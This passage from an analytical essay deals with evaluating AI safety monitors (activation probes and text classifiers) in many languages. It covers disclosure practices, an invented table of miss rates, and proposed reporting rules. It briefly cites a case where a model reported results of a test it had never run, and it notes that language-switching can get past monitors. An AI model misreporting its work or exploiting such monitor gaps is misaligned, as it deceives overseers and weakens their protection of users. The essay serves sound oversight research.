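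Localized prompts made little difference to the retained component in Oppong and colleagues' study, but that measure doesn't include errors at a threshold. Localized prompts can also cover frauds or threats that have no English counterpart. Developers should therefore report results for literal and localized prompts separately, at least until someone has compared their miss rates.

The first test should use the monitor exactly as deployed, because that shows what protection users have had so far. After changing the threshold or the training data, the developer needs to test again with new prompts, because the old ones influenced those changes.

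### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 7, 2026 is about tests of whether models help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and the tests for these dangers are especially concentrated in English.

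The brief recommends that developers choose languages by considering the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, how little text is available in a language, threat activity in the region, and how likely attackers are to exploit weak coverage. It suggests three tiers, with full testing capability for high-priority languages, a basic version for further languages, and a minimum safety floor and some research funding for low-resource languages. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages than this, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

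That exception matters because the tiers alone would give the least testing to the languages an attacker has most reason to try. However, the brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or what the safety floor includes, so a developer that fully tests five languages and one that fully tests fifty could both claim to follow it.

The Frontier Model Forum prefers prompts that native speakers write from scratch. Translated English prompts can sound unnatural and miss harms that don't exist in English-speaking countries. If the English originals have leaked into a model's training data, the translations may be compromised too. A developer that sends prompts about dangerous subjects, such as pathogens, to an outside translation service may also spread the information it wants to contain, and export-control law can restrict who may read those prompts.

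The most useful part of the brief for an auditor is its advice on reporting. It recommends that developers break results down by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by method of attack, rather than rely on a single aggregate score. It also recommends reporting how much human raters disagreed and checking automated judges separately in each language.

The brief does not mention probes, activations or internal monitors. It comes closest when it notes that safety can get worse outside English because of the model, the classifiers around it, or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. An internal monitor is part of the finished product, so the advice covers it in principle. But if the model alone stops 80% of harmful requests in Swahili and the product stops 90%, the difference could come from the monitor, a text filter or the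 product's instructions to the model. To measure the monitor's contribution, the developer would also have to record which requests it flagged. Recording those flags and adding the monitor's threshold to the list of things to report would both extend the Forum's proposal.

### What developers disclose now

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for signs of cyberattacks. The probe sends flagged traffic to a language-model classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. As in Google's cascade, requests that score too low on the probe never reach the classifier.

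The card reports how many harmful examples the safeguards flag for each type of cyberattack, and Fable 5.1's safeguards reach the top of the scale. The card's account of the probe gives no results for individual languages. In a further test, which covered requests to find software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes. If that sample contains only what the probes picked up, it can't show which requests they missed.

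The same card does test the model's own responses to harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, with the probes and other extra safeguards switched off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses were harmless, but this figure combines all seven languages. If the prompts were split evenly among the languages, a single language with a 37% rate of harmful responses could account for all the failures. There is no sign that this happened, but the combined figure doesn't rule it out. The test also includes no low-resource language.

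A test of general knowledge covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and again the card gives only the average, 94.0%. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model could score that low in one of these languages and still average 94.0% overall if it averaged 95.7% in the other 41.

Anthropic also inspected the model's internals with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. An AI investigator used it to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. In one case, the descriptions indicated that the model's activations encoded that it had never run a test whose results it was reporting. Behavioral monitoring had already flagged most of the conversations the investigator read as concerning. If that monitoring misses problems in Hausa, the investigator is unlikely to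 read the conversations that contain them. The account of this work doesn't report findings by language or any test of the tool's descriptions in different languages.

Anthropic has since published a newer card than this one, to accompany the next version, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the newer card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

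OpenAI added internal monitors to its cyber safeguards with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the system pauses an answer when activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, while a separate check decides whether to block it. Similar classifiers help decide which conversations a specially trained safety model should examine. OpenAI tested the system on borderline and dangerous conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples of behavior it hadn't yet seen in use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity helped validate the examples. The card's description of the test data doesn't mention languages.

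None of these descriptions gives a result for a probe or a dictionary feature in a named language, and neither does Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini probes. The companies may have such results internally.

Legal compliance alone doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework is how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The card describes the framework as protocols for assessing and reducing serious risks, and that passage doesn't mention languages. So a developer's statement that it complies with the code isn't evidence that anyone tested a monitor in Amharic. In February 2026, developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognized the need for evaluations in under-represented languages, which is much less specific than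 a duty to publish error rates.

Government institutes have given more practical advice. After the joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes called for human review in each language, more detailed grading criteria and a common technical setup. It also disclosed that some languages had few reviewers and that the results came from one run per language, although trial runs in English, Japanese and Chinese had been consistent. The exercise tested models' answers, but a report on a monitor should include similar details.

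### What a report on one monitor could look like

Suppose a developer trains a probe on English prompts and applies it with the same threshold in every language. The figures below are invented. The matched prompts are harmless requests that use the same alarming words as the harmful prompts. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Language | Source of the test prompts | Harmful prompts missed | Matched harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless messages flagged |
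|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Native speakers | 16 of 200, or 8% (5–13%) | 14 of 200, or 7% (4–11%) | 10 of 1,000, or 1.0% (0.5–1.8%) |
| Hindi | Human translation from English | 26 of 200, or 13% (9–18%) | 18 of 200, or 9% (6–14%) | 9 of 1,000, or 0.9% (0.5–1.7%) |
| Swahili | Native speakers | 62 of 200, or 31% (25–38%) | 20 of 200, or 10% (7–15%) | 6 of 1,000, or 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) |
| Amharic | Native speakers | 33 of 60, or 55% (42–67%) | 9 of 60, or 15% (8–26%) | 1 of 300, or 0.3% (0.1–1.9%) |

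The intervals come from Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. For the one false alarm in 300 Amharic messages, it would give an interval that starts below zero.

The developer would add a few statements to the table:

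- The results apply to one named version of the model and the monitor, at the stated threshold.
- Amharic is the worst language tested, with a miss rate of 55%.
- The product also accepts all other languages, but the monitor's error rates there are unknown. The same is true of messages that mix languages and of Hindi or Amharic in Latin letters.
- Two native speakers reviewed each prompt, and the report gives their rate of disagreement for each language.

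Someone who saw only the last column would think the monitor worked best in Amharic. The miss rate across all 660 harmful prompts is 21%, which is far from the rate in any of the four languages. The Amharic sample is small but large enough to reveal the failure, since even the lower end of its interval is far above the English rate. The worst of several results may be partly bad luck, but if the developer widens the intervals so that all four miss rates fall inside them with 95% confidence, the Amharic interval runs from 39% to 70%, which is still poor.

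The table also helps the developer decide what to fix. In Swahili, the monitor misses many more harmful prompts than in English and flags ordinary messages slightly less often. This suggests a lower threshold would help, though probably not enough, because the monitor already flags more of the matched harmless prompts than in English. In Amharic, both error rates on the harder prompts are much higher, so the developer would need better training data and perhaps a different layer.

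### Three rules for using such a report

The most lenient rule that a regulator or a company's own safety policy could set would only require the developer to publish the table. The developer could go on using the monitor in Amharic. Disclosure requires little beyond the tests, and customers could avoid the product or add their own safeguards. But if the rule covers only tests that the developer chooses to run, a developer who expects a bad Amharic result can skip that test, so the rule would also have to require a list of untested languages.

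A second rule would set a minimum standard in each language. It might require the upper ends of the intervals to be below 20% for misses and below 15% for false alarms on matched prompts. English and Hindi would pass, and Swahili and Amharic would fail. The rule would give developers a reason to improve, but also to choose easy prompts. Someone would also have to set the limits and decide what happens when a language fails.

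A third rule would limit the safety claim to the languages in which tests support it. The developer in the example could cite the monitor as a safeguard for English and, with a note about the translated prompts, for Hindi. For Swahili and Amharic, it could cite only the measured rates, because the monitor failed the tests in those languages. For every other language, the safety case would have to rely on something else, such as evidence that the model refuses harmful requests. This rule directly prevents false assurance, and even a developer that can't afford more tests can follow it. But it changes only what the developer claims, so it may not make Swahili speakers any safer.

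The third rule is the best starting point, because no developer has a good reason to claim more than its tests support. It should be paired with disclosure so that outsiders can check the claim. The minimum standard is harder to justify for every language at once, but it is reasonable for languages in which a company advertises its product. OpenAI, for example, already refers GPT-5.6 users to a list of the languages ChatGPT supports, and such a list could determine which languages the standard covers first.

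When the probe fails in a language, the developer can still screen that language by sending all its messages straight to the more expensive language-model check, rather than only those the probe flags. If that check costs as much as running the model and 3% of traffic is in such languages, the total cost rises by about 3%. The developer also needs to test the check in those languages.

### Objections and replies

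A developer can report by language without testing every language, as long as it names the languages it has tested and treats the rest as unknown. Testing all 7,000 languages would take 413,000 harmful prompts, at 59 per language, the smallest number that could support a miss rate below 5%. Existing benchmarks cover far fewer languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers Chinese, French and English, with five more languages planned. A developer could start with 20 harmful prompts in each of many languages to find the severe failures, then test more prompts where the results are unclear.

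The shortage of qualified people is more serious. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons in Khmer, for example, requires both knowledge of biology and fluency in Khmer, and few people have both. Two people can divide the work, with a Khmer speaker checking that the prompt sounds natural and the translation is accurate, and a biologist judging the danger from the translation. They would still miss dangers that depend on local circumstances, such as which materials are easy to buy in Cambodia. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that public AI institutes bring native-speaking experts together and provide secure facilities. Shared test sets would also spare each company from hiring its own Khmer speakers, but a developer with access to the prompts could train its monitor on them, so the institutes would have to keep some prompts secret.

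Real messages don't always fit into one language's row of a table, because people mix Swahili with English or write Hindi in Latin letters. Attackers can do this on purpose. Twenty languages make 190 pairs, before counting scripts and dialects, so a developer can't test every combination. But a few, such as Swahili with English, are common enough to report in their own rows. For attacks, a better approach is for the developer to let native speakers try any mixture they like and report how often the monitor misses the result. That rate would show whether switching languages is an easy way past the monitor, though it wouldn't describe ordinary traffic.

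The strongest objection is that strict rules could harm the people they are meant to protect. A company whose model fails the standard in Amharic might decide the market is too small to justify the expense and block the language. Amharic speakers would then lose the model's help with schoolwork and medical questions because a few people might misuse it. Disclosure and limited claims create much less pressure to withdraw than a minimum standard does. A regulator that does set a standard should let companies use a stricter fallback instead of withdrawing the language.

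Fallbacks can also treat languages unequally, though. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that Fable 5.1's safeguards flag. A developer without a reliable monitor for Amharic could send every Amharic conversation to a weaker model. That would limit the danger but give Amharic speakers a worse product even for harmless requests. Sending their messages through the more expensive check is fairer, since the developer bears most of the cost. If that check doesn't work in Amharic either, the developer has to make some choice between safety and service, and should at least say publicly which one it has made.

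### Translating first, or reading the text instead

A developer could avoid much of this work by translating messages into English before monitoring them. Suppose a translator preserves the harmful meaning in a share q of harmful requests. If the English monitor misses 8% of those, as in the invented report, and misses every request that loses its meaning, the total miss rate is

1 − 0.92q

With q at 0.9, the monitor would miss about 17% of harmful Swahili requests after translation, well below the 31% it misses when reading Swahili directly. Translation would reduce misses in Swahili if q were above 0.75, and in Amharic if it were above 0.49. A developer can estimate q by asking native speakers to compare a sample of harmful requests with their translations. The developer also needs to check for false alarms, because a bad translation can make a harmless request look harmful.

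The drawback of translation is the extra computation. The translator has to run, and the model then has to process the translated message to produce new activations. If the monitor watches the model's answers as well as the user's messages, the system has to translate those while the model is writing. The developers of HaloGuard also found that some translation models refuse to translate harmful text, which could be useful if the monitoring system counted a refusal as an alarm. Translation makes more sense as a second check on a small share of the traffic, or as a temporary measure in languages where the probe has failed, than as a replacement for the probe everywhere.

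Text classifiers need fewer validations than activation classifiers because several models can share one. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A company with four models and 20 languages would need to validate its activation classifiers 80 times, once per model and language, but could validate a shared text classifier 20 times. If the company releases the text classifier, outsiders can also test it without access to a private model's activations.

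A text classifier may still fail in the same languages as a probe. OpenAI tested its open text classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, on professionally translated exam questions in 14 languages, and it did as well as the general model it is based on. According to the technical report, this test covers chat answers and doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content. Answering a chemistry question in Swahili is evidence that a model understands the language, but a classifier also has to recognize a dangerous request and apply a policy to it. Developers who choose a text classifier therefore need a table like the one above for it too.

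Using both kinds of classifier may be better than choosing between them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI passes a conversation to its safety model if either an activation classifier or an updated version of its earlier topic classifiers flags it. If a probe misses 31% of harmful Swahili requests and a text classifier misses 20%, between 0% and 20% could get past both, depending on how much their misses overlap. To measure the overlap, the developer has to run both on the same harmful Swahili requests and count those that neither flags. The combination would also raise more false alarms than either classifier alone.
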